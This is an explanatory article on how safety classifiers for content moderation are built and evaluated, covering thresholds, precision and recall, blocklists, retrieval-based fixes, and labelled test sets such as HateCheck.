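# Category-level evaluation and generalisation of safety classifiers for content moderation

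## Safety classifiers, risk categories and the errors they make

A safety classifier is a model that scores or labels content against a content policy, the written rules on what a service allows. Social networks run classifiers on posts, and chatbot companies run them on users' prompts and the chatbot's replies. Human reviewers could not do this work alone. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter. Software therefore makes the first pass, and some of its decisions are wrong.

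When a safety classifier mislabels an input, its developers can correct the label it gives that input, or they can try to make it more accurate on the whole category of content the input belongs to. Both are commonly called fixing the classifier, but a successful correction on one input is very weak evidence that the classifier has improved on the rest of the category.

### From an input to an action

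OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to a free service that scores text and images, gives the complete output for a single frame from a war film. The model returned 13 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. Violence scored 0.86, graphic violence scored 0.38, and the other eleven categories scored below 0.003. The service then flags an input when a score is above a threshold. It flagged this frame for violence but not for graphic violence. Text goes through the same steps.

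After a classifier flags content, the platform or developer still has to choose what to do with it. OpenAI leaves this choice to the developer, who can let the content through, filter it out, send it to a person for review or act against the account. Meta (2022) describes the same split on its own platforms, where one model predicts whether a post belongs to a category such as hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human team. The split matters because a correct score can still lead to a bad action. For example, a classifier may correctly score a war film as violent, but a film-review site has no reason to block it. A classifier can also flag a chatbot's refusal simply because the refusal discusses the harmful subject, which is one reason to use scores as inputs to a policy rather than to block content automatically.

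Developers can also add their own threshold. Mozilla.ai's software wrapper for the service, documented in *OpenAI Moderation*, rejects an input if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds the developer's threshold, which is 0.5 by default. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibrating.

For chatbots, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) separates prompt moderation, which judges whether the user's request is unsafe, from response moderation, which judges whether the reply is unsafe given the prompt. The prompt matters because a reply such as "Yes, about two hours" can be harmless or harmful depending on the question. A dangerous request may also receive a safe refusal. A classifier can therefore be good at one task and poor at the other.

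### Three ways to build one

OpenAI's service is a trained multi-category classifier. OpenAI collects examples, labels them under a policy and trains a model to reproduce the labels. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version, built by replacing the last layer of a small language model with eight separate output networks, one per category, because a single shared output let the categories interfere with one another. A classifier of this kind is not given the policy. It has to infer the rules from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. If the rules change, it has to be retrained.

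A guard model is a safety classifier built on a language model, and many guard models come with a fixed list of harms. According to Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard*, Meta's Llama Guard receives the conversation and a list of 14 hazard categories, then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories violated. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* uses 23 categories. Some of these models give a verdict without a score, so developers have no threshold to adjust.

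The third type receives the written policy along with each input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets this out compactly: the input is a task instruction, a policy and the content, joined into one text, and the output is a probability of violation that the system compares with a threshold. *Shieldstral* (2026) reduces the policy to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes violence. The model computes a raw value for the answer "yes" and another for "no", and turns the two into a score:

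$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Equal values give 0.5, which is also the default threshold. The argument for this design is that no fixed list suits everyone. Material that is ordinary on a tool for cybersecurity researchers could be harmful on a mental health platform, but a model with a fixed list labels it the same way on both.

The last two types overlap. *Llama Guard 4* was trained on its own list of harms but can take a different list at the time of use. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested it this way with the social network Bluesky's policy. A model that can take a new policy may still apply it poorly.

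### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 posts, of which 100 really violate the policy. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Violating | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Suppose a classifier flags 80 of 100 violating inputs and 45 of 900 permitted ones. Its recall, the share of violating inputs it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of permitted inputs it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that violate the policy, is 80 of 125, or 64%. More than a third of the flags are wrong despite the low false positive rate, because permitted inputs outnumber violating ones nine to one. At the same recall and false positive rate, precision falls further as violations become rarer.

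Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 93.5% in this example, but a classifier that flagged nothing would get 90%. For this reason, Google advises against using accuracy for imbalanced data in its machine-learning course. Researchers often report F1 instead, which is 71% here. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two.

Live platforms tend to publish precision but not recall. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. These figures don't show how much violating content the systems missed. A platform that removed only the most blatant posts could have very high precision and very low recall.

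### Moving the threshold

At a higher threshold, the classifier might flag 60 of the violating posts and only 9 of the permitted ones. Recall would fall to 60% and the false positive rate to 1%, while precision would rise to 87%. At a lower threshold, it might flag 90 violating posts and 135 permitted ones, giving 90% recall, a 15% false positive rate and 40% precision. The model and its scores are the same in both cases, but someone who saw only the recall figures would think they came from two classifiers, one much better than the other.

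Google's *Classification* shows how to separate the quality of a classifier from the choice of threshold. Plotting recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold gives a curve. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along this curve, while a better classifier has a higher curve. The area under the curve does not depend on any one threshold, and equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen violating input higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. When violations are rare, a curve of precision against recall can be more informative for comparing classifiers.

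The right threshold depends on the consequences of each type of error at that point in the system. For material on biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers with high recall to select content for a slower reasoning model to review. A false alarm at that stage wastes some computing time, which is less serious than wrongly closing someone's account.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model from Alibaba that sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe. Users can run the same model in strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts it as safe. On the Aegis test set, the largest version has an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On a test set from OpenAI, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The two sets draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places, and each mode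 scores higher on the set whose line it matches. The report's headline average for English prompts, 90.0, uses the better mode for each test set. Either mode on its own averages about 86 across the same seven sets, which is closer to what a developer who must pick one would get.

Something similar happened on Facebook in early 2025, when Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems to make fewer wrongful removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) records that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half. Over the same period, the share of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to more people sharing such content and partly to the work on reducing mistakes. Both changes are in the direction expected from the curve, but the higher thresholds may not fully explain them, because Meta also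 switched off some faulty systems and gave other classifiers more signals.

A system has become better at distinguishing violating from non-violating content if both types of error fall, or if one falls while the other stays the same. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that new AI systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. A threshold change alone would not normally produce both improvements, but the size of the gain is hard to judge because Meta does not give the underlying counts.

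### What a risk category contains

A risk category is a kind of content that a policy names and defines. The definition has to cover permitted content as well as violating content. For example, the hierarchy for hateful content in Markov and colleagues has two levels that violate the policy. The top level is hateful content that threatens violence or calls for it against a group, and the next is derogatory stereotypes and support for hateful statements. The hierarchy also lists two kinds of permitted text: neutral statements that mention a group's identity, and hateful words in a context that changes their meaning, such as a quotation that someone comments on. The classifier has one output for hateful content as a whole and another for the threatening subcategory, so a threat against a group should score high on both, and a news report quoting the threat should score low on both.

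That news report is a contrast case, a permitted input that closely resembles a violating one. Contrast cases reveal a classifier's shortcuts. Markov and colleagues found that their model could flag the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 were hateful and 4 were not, including one warning that threatening immigrants leads to jail. The model had probably learned to treat the phrase itself as a sign of hate instead of considering how each sentence used it.

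Good scores on ordinary tests can hide very poor judgement near the boundary between harmless and harmful prompts. In *Nemotron Content Safety*, Mozilla.ai measured another NVIDIA guard model and found F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.89 on four general test sets. The same model wrongly flagged 26% of the prompts in XSTest and 67% of those in OR-Bench, two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Both sets are deliberately difficult, so these rates don't estimate how often the model would wrongly flag ordinary users' prompts.

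Policies draw that boundary differently. OpenAI has separate categories for hate and harassment, and counts hateful content about chess players as harassment because they are not a protected group. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* puts hate speech, harassment and threats into one category, "unethical acts", together with defamation and some misinformation. An error rate for "hate" therefore depends on the definition used, and two classifiers with different definitions can disagree about a post without either being wrong by its own definition.

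### How far an improvement can reach

A classifier might miss a veiled threat in a comment under a photograph of someone's shop: "Nice place. Shame if something happened to it." If its developers change something and the classifier then flags the comment, that success might carry over to other inputs to any of four degrees.

The change may affect only copies of the comment, including screenshots and versions with different punctuation. Software is very good at finding such copies, and Meta describes systems that find the same content millions of times. But content that looks nearly identical can still need a different decision. In Meta's example, a screenshot of a misleading health post differs from the original only by a menu bar and should get the same decision. Another image looks almost the same, but two changed words make its headline true.

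A change that generalises further also catches other inputs with the same pattern, such as "Lovely car. Pity if it got scratched." Inputs that share a template form a scenario family, and a classifier tends to get them right or wrong together. Fifty of them in a test set therefore provide much less information than fifty independent tests.

The category also includes other kinds of threat, such as a countdown or a demand with the "or else" left unsaid. It has permitted content too, such as a shopkeeper quoting a threatening comment to the police. A category-level improvement is a lower error rate across this whole range, including on inputs the developers did not use when changing the classifier.

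The last degree of generalisation is to categories and policies that the classifier was not trained on, such as a game forum's own rule about discussing cheats. *Shieldstral* aims for this and tests its model on a separately designed tree of categories, with 52 at the lowest level and a hand-written question for every category. The model achieved an F1 score of 91.3%. But the test mixes new categories with redrawn versions of familiar ones, such as physical violence, and language models wrote its examples using much the same method of paired rewriting that produced part of the training data. The score is therefore good evidence that the model can follow a reworded policy, but weaker evidence of how it handles harms that are entirely new to it.

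## Correcting one input and improving a whole category

If a classifier misses the veiled threat under the shop photograph, its developers could make it flag that comment in several ways. Some fixes would change only that verdict, while others would also catch reworded threats or start flagging harmless remarks about shops. The differences are easy to see in Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft moderation service that offers exact matching, similarity matching and a trained category.

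### Blocklists

A blocklist is a list of words or phrases that software flags wherever they appear. Azure allows each developer 10,000 entries in total, each up to 128 characters long. Microsoft says a new entry usually takes effect within five minutes. The service reports which entry matched, and the developer can set it to stop at a match so that its trained models never score the text.

Blocklists only match exact text, so an entry containing the whole shop comment would catch copies of it but miss the same threat in other words. Shorter entries catch more threats but also match more harmless text. One of Microsoft's sample entries is the word "bleed", which matches a sample threat but would also match first-aid advice about cuts that bleed. A blocklist can't allow a word in one sentence and block it in another.

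Meta does something similar with images. When its reviewers decide that an image breaks the rules, they can add it to a bank, and software then removes other posts containing it. A wrong entry repeats one person's mistake across the platform. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that Meta had wrongly banked a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, which led to mass removals. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank. Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes early tests of a tool that uses successful appeals to find bad entries.

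### Matching by similarity

Software has to compare meaning to catch rewordings. An embedding model turns each text, image or video into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and items with similar content get similar embeddings. Developers store the embeddings of some known violations, and the software flags new items whose similarity to any of them is above a threshold.

Microsoft's *Custom categories (rapid)* describes a service built around this kind of search. The developer creates an "incident" with a description and adds up to 1,000 sample texts or images. There is no training step. Han (2024) says in *Announcing Custom Categories Public Preview in Azure AI Content Safety* that deployment takes about an hour for text and a few minutes for images.

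TikTok uses the same approach for new trends in videos that break its rules. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 25 trends, using 5% of the videos in each as samples to search for the rest. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.96, compared with 0.35 for a trained classifier that had not seen the trends. On three live trends, the search found more than 95% of the videos and the classifier found less than 3%. TikTok could respond to a new trend within a day, instead of the five days it typically took to update a classifier.

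This is good evidence that similarity search can find more videos from a trend once someone has found a few examples, but not that it can find the rest of the category, because the violating test videos came from the same trends as the samples. The permitted videos in the 25-trend test were chosen at random, so few of them would have closely resembled the violating ones. The speed also depends on earlier training. TikTok trained its embedding models on 430 million videos, more than half of them with detailed labels, because visual resemblance alone was a poor guide to which videos shared a risk.

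This method has the most trouble with permitted content that resembles a violation. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, researchers selected the 1,000 unmoderated Bluesky posts most similar to a sample of posts that Bluesky had moderated. On review, they judged 34.6% to be violations that Bluesky had missed and the other 65.4% to be permitted, so a rule that flagged all 1,000 would have been wrong about two times in three. The selection excluded violations that Bluesky had already caught, so the proportion of permitted posts among all near neighbours would be lower. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but bring the method closer to exact matching.

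### Retrieving labelled examples

A news report that quotes the shop comment may have an embedding very close to the comment's own. A language model is more likely to tell them apart if it sees labelled examples of both threats and permitted quotations. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind built at Meta. It has a library of prompts, each with a label, an embedding and a short explanation. For every new prompt, the system retrieves the two nearest safe entries and the two nearest unsafe ones and gives them to a guard model. The score is the probability the guard model assigns to the answer "unsafe".

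Developers correct a miss by adding an entry to the library. Chen and colleagues call this semantic hotfixing and estimate that a change takes effect within minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

Chen and colleagues trained the guard model on one collection of prompts, CoPro, and tested it on another, I2P++. With a library drawn only from CoPro, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.229. Adding 1,691 entries from I2P++ and a smaller collection raised it to 0.791 without retraining. They also averaged the score over the original prompts and eight automatically altered versions, such as versions with typing errors. This average rose from 0.235 with no added entries to 0.501 with 212, 0.577 with 850 and 0.677 with all 1,691. The smallest addition produced 60% of the gain, probably because they used clustering to choose entries that represented different groups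 of prompts.

I2P++ is a fairly easy test for this method. Its unsafe prompts come from one source and its safe ones are photo captions from another, so the retrieved entries may have helped partly by letting the model recognise a prompt's source. The new entries also came from the same collections as the test prompts.

The benefit for altered text was smaller when the collection was familiar. On CoPro, Class-RAG and a model fine-tuned without retrieval both scored 1.000 on unaltered prompts. Averaged over the unaltered and altered versions, Class-RAG scored 0.938 and the other model 0.908. On a second CoPro test set, less like the training data, the averages were 0.920 and 0.915.

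Chen and colleagues then reversed every label in the library to see whether the model would follow them. The verdict changed to "unsafe" for 99.49% of safe prompts but to "safe" for only 12.29% of unsafe prompts, which they attribute to the safety training of the underlying language model. A new entry is therefore much more likely to correct a miss than a false alarm.

This may partly explain a result in *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested Class-RAG on posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu about antagonism between men and women, before and after a policy change moved some posts to lower risk levels. Class-RAG's average precision fell from 79.5% to 66.0%, and its recall from 78.6% to 66.1%. The new policy required more lenient verdicts, the kind that Class-RAG's model was slow to adopt in the reversed-label test.

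Lu and colleagues' own system, CaseLaw, makes the final decision by a vote among the 16 nearest cases in its library rather than with a language model. A case can vote only if the new post's similarity to it meets that case's own threshold, which is higher for cases where the risk is implicit. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer. After the policy change, the researchers updated the labels in the library, and average precision and recall each fell by less than two percentage points.

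They also varied the library. Going from 1,000 cases to 40,000 raised the average F1 score from 64.0 to 83.8. But when three quarters of the 40,000 cases had near-duplicates in the library, the score was only 69.5. Teams that add every report from a run of similar ones could therefore make their results worse. The experiment kept the library at a fixed size, so the near-duplicates replaced distinct cases. Adding them without removing other cases would probably do less harm, although they could still outvote a better match.

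In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report that Google's retrieval-based system for moderating adverts can begin enforcing against a new violation pattern within days. They found it better than more traditional models at both memorisation and generalisation, but their abstract gives no error rates. Separate figures for each would be useful, because memorisation alone would be enough to handle repeats of a known advert.

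Whether retrieved examples help also depends on the model. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, October 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that take written instructions but return a choice or a probability instead of generated text. Each model answered the same question about each post with and without the five most similar labelled posts. The table gives the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, where 0.5 is chance.

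| Test set | Jev alone | Jev with examples | Laya alone | Laya with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 0.789 | 0.816 | 0.800 | 0.702 |
| HateXplain (offensive posts) | 0.749 | 0.755 | 0.604 | 0.515 |
| ModerationBench (Bluesky posts) | 0.902 | 0.940 | 0.658 | 0.723 |

Jev improved on all three sets, though only slightly on HateXplain. Laya became much worse on two of them. On HateXplain, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 43.3%, but its F1 score rose from 57.3% to 59.3% because it flagged many more posts. A team that looked only at F1 would have concluded that the examples had helped.

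The ModerationBench result seems to conflict with *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, which introduced that test set and found that the nearest examples made models flag too much. The two studies used different models and chose examples differently. In the earlier study, each prompt contained ten similar moderated posts for every type of violation but only ten safe posts, which the researchers did not choose for similarity. Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the nearest posts regardless of label, so the examples could include permitted posts that closely resembled the one under review. From this evidence, I think a library needs such contrast cases as well as violations.

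### Training a category

For Azure's standard custom categories, the developer writes a definition of up to 1,000 characters and supplies 50 to 5,000 examples of the content to detect. Examples of permitted content are optional. A language model generates more training examples, and the service trains a new classifier on the enlarged set. Microsoft's *Quickstart*, which uses wilderness survival advice as its sample category, estimates that the whole process takes about five to ten hours.

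The trained classifier does not look up stored examples. It might recognise a question about purifying stream water as survival advice even if none of the examples mentioned water. But developers have less control over what it learns. Fifty rewordings of the shop comment would meet Azure's minimum, but would probably produce a good detector of only that pattern. If the developer left permitted quotations out of the examples, the classifier might flag those too.

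Retraining the classifier can change any verdict in the category, including verdicts that were correct before. Azure numbers each version so that developers can trace earlier ones, and Microsoft advises them to test the retrained classifier on content they did not use for training. The service returns only yes or no, so a developer who finds too many false alarms can't reduce them by raising a threshold.

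### How many misses each fix removes

A category's miss rate is 1 minus its recall. If the developers divide the category into patterns that cover all of it without overlapping, the miss rate is

$$M = \sum_i w_i m_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of the category's violating inputs that follow pattern $i$, and $m_i$ is the classifier's miss rate on that pattern. A fix can make a big difference to the whole category only if it affects patterns that are common and that the classifier often misses.

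Suppose users publish 1,000 violating posts a day and the classifier misses 200. One pattern makes up 2% of the category, or 20 posts, and the classifier misses 12 of them (60%).

| Change | Misses removed | Misses left | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one post | 1 | 199 | 19.9% |
| Fix the whole pattern | 12 | 188 | 18.8% |
| Cut misses by a quarter in every pattern | 50 | 150 | 15.0% |

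Crediting the single correction with even one prevented miss is generous, because on later days it only helps if someone posts the same thing again. The pattern fix catches every violating post that fits its pattern, but it removes less than a quarter as many misses as a modest improvement across the whole category. The same arithmetic applies to TikTok's trends. If a trend makes up 0.1% of a category, raising recall on it from 3% to 95% prevents only about one miss per 1,000 violating posts.

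The broad change may also produce more false alarms. Suppose the platform has a million permitted posts a day, and the change raises the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.7%. The classifier would then wrongly flag 7,000 posts instead of 5,000. It would catch 50 more violations but raise 2,000 more false alarms, or 40 for each additional violation caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is and on whether a flag deletes a post or only sends it to a reviewer.

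Narrow fixes need the same check, because the blocklist entry "bleed" could easily flag more first-aid advice than threats. The shares in the formula also change over time, as trends fade and people try new wordings to get past the classifier, so a pattern that is rare today may be worth fixing before it grows.

### When to correct a single input

During an incident, a five-minute fix can prevent harm that would continue through ten hours of training. It is also easier to trace and undo than retraining. If a blocklist entry causes false alarms, the developer can see which entry matched and delete it. It is much harder to work out which training examples led a retrained model to a verdict.

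For some content, exact copies cause much of the harm. In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), which enforces this duty, says it took effect on 19 May 2026. If people repost one image a thousand times, that image accounts for a thousand posts, and matching copies is the right way to deal with them. Generalising to similar-looking images would be a mistake, because software can't determine from an image whether the person in it consented.

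Fixing a single input is misleading when a team treats it as evidence about the whole category. Suppose a developer adds the shop comment to a blocklist, confirms that the system now flags it, and marks the problem "veiled threats missed" as solved. The check was almost certain to pass because the input was identical to the new entry. If the team handled every report this way, its records would list every known failure as solved, while new threats in different words got through almost as often as before. The developer can reasonably close the report about that comment, but the problem with veiled threats should stay open until the miss rate falls on held-out examples without an unacceptable rise in false alarms on permitted comments that resemble them.

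## Building a labelled set of scenarios for a category

To measure how often a classifier misses veiled threats, developers need a set of scenarios with labels they trust. A scenario is a described situation, such as a stranger hinting that a shop might get damaged, with a correct label and one or more test inputs. The set should cover the whole category, including permitted content that looks like a violation.

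The method comes from software testing, where programmers often check that particular inputs produce the right outputs without looking at the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to language models under the name CheckList. The tester fills in a grid with a row for each ability the model needs, such as understanding negation, and a column for each of three types of test. The simplest type is a batch of short examples with known labels. The second changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as replacing "shop" with "café" when testing a threat classifier. The third makes a change that should move the score in a known direction. For example, adding "or else" to a demand shouldn't lower the threat score.

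Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test a commercial service that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The service failed on 76.4% of a batch of simple negated sentences like "I didn't love the food". In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to hate speech. It is a good example to follow because it explains how the researchers chose, wrote and checked the 3,728 cases in their test set.

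### From a definition to a list of patterns

HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. It lists the protected characteristics, such as age, disability, race, religion and sex. This settles many labels in advance. For example, an insult aimed at all artists doesn't count as hate speech.

Written exclusions settle other borderline cases. The 2022 policy in Markov et al. excludes medical and sex education material from its sexual content category, and neutral depictions in context from its violence category. Without such exclusions, annotators have to guess and may label the same input differently.

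The next step is to list the patterns that the category takes. Röttger and colleagues did this for online hate by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on it. Most of the interviewees had been targets of online hate themselves, and most had no technical background. When asked what content they had seen moderation systems get wrong, several described people whose posts were flagged after they quoted a hateful post to criticise it.

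The reviews and interviews for HateCheck produced 59 candidate "functionalities", each a specific kind of content that a classifier should label correctly. The researchers kept 29. They dropped any that needed images, other languages or the surrounding conversation, and any without broad agreement on the right label. They dropped humour because whether a joke is hateful depends heavily on the values of the person judging it. These choices made the labels much more reliable but removed some of the hardest content. A good score on HateCheck is therefore no evidence that a classifier can handle hateful jokes, or remarks that are hateful only as a reply to something else.

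The same steps would give a set for veiled threats. The examples below are invented.

| Pattern | Violating input | Contrast case |
|---|---|---|
| False concern | "Nice place. Shame if something happened to it." | "Someone wrote 'shame if something happened to it' under my photo. Should I call the police?" |
| Countdown | "Three days left. You know what I mean." | "Three days left. You know you want these shoes." |
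| Unfinished demand | "Delete that review, or else." | "Water the basil, or else it dies." |

The inputs in the middle column need a note about context. "Delete that review, or else" could be a joke between friends, so the scenario should specify that the writer is a stranger. If the classifier receives only the text, the developers have to decide whether the text alone is enough to determine the label, and leave the case out if it isn't.

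### Contrast cases

HateCheck has 29 functionalities, of which 18 are expressions of hate and 11 are contrast cases, which are permitted but differ as little as possible from hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" differs from its hateful counterpart by one word, so a classifier that reacts only to the mention of immigrants will label both the same way and get one wrong.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed making small edits to existing test inputs, usually ones that change the correct label, as a method for language tests in general. They did this for ten datasets, and models did much worse on the edited inputs, by up to 25% in some cases. One person could produce roughly 1,000 edited inputs in about a week.

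Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who designed the dataset write the edits themselves, without checking each one against a model. Otherwise the writers tend to keep the edits that a particular model gets wrong, and the set overrepresents that model's weaknesses. If a team then compares a classifier before and after a change, using cases picked because the old version failed them, the new version may look better partly because it makes different mistakes.

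They also propose a stricter score called consistency, which counts a group of related inputs as correct only when a model labels every input in it correctly. Suppose a team has 100 threats, each paired with a harmless look-alike. A classifier that flags all 200 inputs has an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of zero. Another classifier with the same accuracy might label both members of 50 pairs correctly, which gives a consistency of 50%.

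### What HateCheck revealed

Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective, a moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit, in December 2020. It classified 76.6% of all cases correctly, but its accuracy varied widely across functionalities.

| Kind of text | Correct label | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | Hateful | 100.0% |
| Explicit strong hatred | Hateful | 98.6% |
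| Implicit insult | Hateful | 85.0% |
| Neutral mention of a group | Permitted | 84.1% |
| Denunciation that quotes hate | Permitted | 15.6% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Permitted | 3.8% |

Perspective was excellent at detecting hateful phrases, but it wrongly flagged 146 of the 173 denunciations that quoted hate, which was the problem the interviewees had described.

A high score on the permitted cases can mislead too. SiftNinja, another commercial service, got 79.8% of the quoted denunciations right, but it caught only 7.9% of explicit strong hatred. It did well on denunciations because it flagged very little. The overall score also depends on the mix of cases. Hateful cases make up 68.8% of HateCheck, so a program that flagged everything would score 68.8%, higher than the two research models in the study, which scored 63.2% and 60.2%.

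Newer language models still struggle with quoted hate. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) built similar tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese for *SEAHateCheck* and ran much newer models on them. Without further training, the models generally did well on direct threats and slurs, and did worst on posts that quoted or mentioned hate in order to condemn it.

HateCheck is better at finding weaknesses than at proving strengths. A score of 15.6% on quoted denunciations is clear evidence of a problem, but a score of 98.6% on short, blunt sentences doesn't mean Perspective caught that share of the explicit hatred on a real platform, where posts are longer and messier. Röttger and colleagues make the same point and recommend using HateCheck alongside tests on real hate speech.

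### Three ways to fill the set

HateCheck relies mainly on handwritten templates. The researchers wrote sentences with a gap for a group's name or a slur, and software filled the gaps. In the first version of the set, 460 templates produced 3,495 of the 3,901 cases, and the researchers wrote the other 406 individually.

Templates allow clean comparisons between groups. HateCheck uses the same sentences for seven groups, so a difference in accuracy between groups can't come from one group having harder sentences. One of the research models correctly classified 34.9% of the template cases about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other six groups. But the cases average fewer than nine words and contain only wordings the writers thought of. The cases from each template also form a single scenario family.

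Developers can also start from written policies and have a language model write the inputs. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also called Poly-Guard, is a test set built this way. A software agent collected more than 150 policy documents from eight areas, including social media, finance, law and education. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules and group them into more than 400 risk categories. Language models with weak safety training then wrote inputs that broke each rule, and the researchers used further prompts to generate permitted versions on the same topic. The test set contains over 100,000 items, roughly 100 per rule.

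Using a language model to generate scenarios from a platform's rules lets a small team test 400 categories, which it could not do by hand. Each scenario is also linked to a rule, so developers can see which rules a classifier enforces badly. This is useful because Kang and colleagues found that guard models' performance varied widely across categories. However, people may break a rule using phrasing that appears in neither the rule nor the generated scenarios. The labels are also less certain, because a model instructed to break a rule may write something harmless, and a model instructed to write a permitted version may leave the violation in.

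Ng and colleagues measured how often such mistakes happen in their own set, which contains template cases and cases written by a language model. Native speakers checked 100 generated cases in each of the four languages. Their judgements matched the intended label 80% to 91% of the time, compared with 95% to 98% for the template cases. They judged that only 47% to 70% of the generated cases tested the intended functionality. A newer model writing in English would probably do better, but these results are a good reason to have people check a sample before trusting a generated set.

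The third source is real content, which has the slang, spelling and length of actual posts. It is also the only source of the three that can show how common each pattern is, provided the sample is random. But violations are rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. At those rates, a team would have to label about 250,000 random prompts to find 100 cases of self-harm, and almost 600,000 to find 100 hateful threats.

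To save effort, developers often use the current classifier to select which content people label. This works well for finding training examples, but it is risky for a test set. Violations with very low scores rarely get selected, so the test set will contain too few of the worst misses and the classifier's measured recall will be too high. A partial solution is to also label some randomly chosen low-scoring content, even though most of it will be permitted.

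Collections of real posts can also be narrower than they look. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) cites a well-known set of tweets in which a single author wrote 70% of the sexist examples and a single author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier could score well on such a set by learning one person's habits. The paper also reports that in HateXplain, another set of real posts, 85% of the sentences containing ordinary words for minority groups were labelled "hate speech". That leaves very few contrast cases, so the set can't properly test whether a classifier treats the mention of a group as hateful.

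Public collections may also differ from the traffic a classifier will handle. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets performed poorly on OpenAI's own traffic, where texts were usually much longer. A team with enough resources should probably use all three sources and report a separate score for each. Handwritten pairs are best for finding shortcuts, generated inputs are best for covering many rules, and real samples show whether the other two resemble what users write.

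### Checking the labels

Teams usually have several people label the same inputs and measure how often they agree. Percentage agreement, like accuracy, is misleading when violations are rare. If 0.04% of prompts involve self-harm, an annotator who labels every prompt "permitted" without reading it will agree with a perfect annotator 99.96% of the time.

Kappa is a measure that corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $P_o$, with the agreement that would occur by chance, $P_e$, if annotators gave out the same proportions of labels at random:

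$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Suppose two people label 1,000 posts. Each marks 10 as violating, but they agree on only 5 of those. They disagree about 10 posts in total, so their agreement is 99%. By chance they would agree on 98.02%, which gives a kappa of (0.99 − 0.9802) / 0.0198, or about 0.49. This describes their labelling much better than 99% does, because they agree on only half of the violations that each of them finds.

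Ten trained annotators labelled the HateCheck cases, with five people on each case, and their agreement was very high (kappa 0.93). This is partly because the researchers had already left out disputed kinds of content, so the high kappa doesn't mean that hate speech in general is easy to label. In 22 cases, fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these and all other cases made from the same templates, 173 in total, so that every group would still have the same sentences.

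Disputed cases are sometimes worth keeping. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to ten other languages and found more disagreement. The project's language experts reviewed it and concluded that most of it came from annotators who had not followed the guidelines, for instance by labelling obvious slurs as harmless. The researchers therefore kept every case and published all the annotators' labels. A team needs to rewrite the policy or drop the case when the disagreement comes from an unclear policy, but dropping a case because annotators were careless would throw away a good test.

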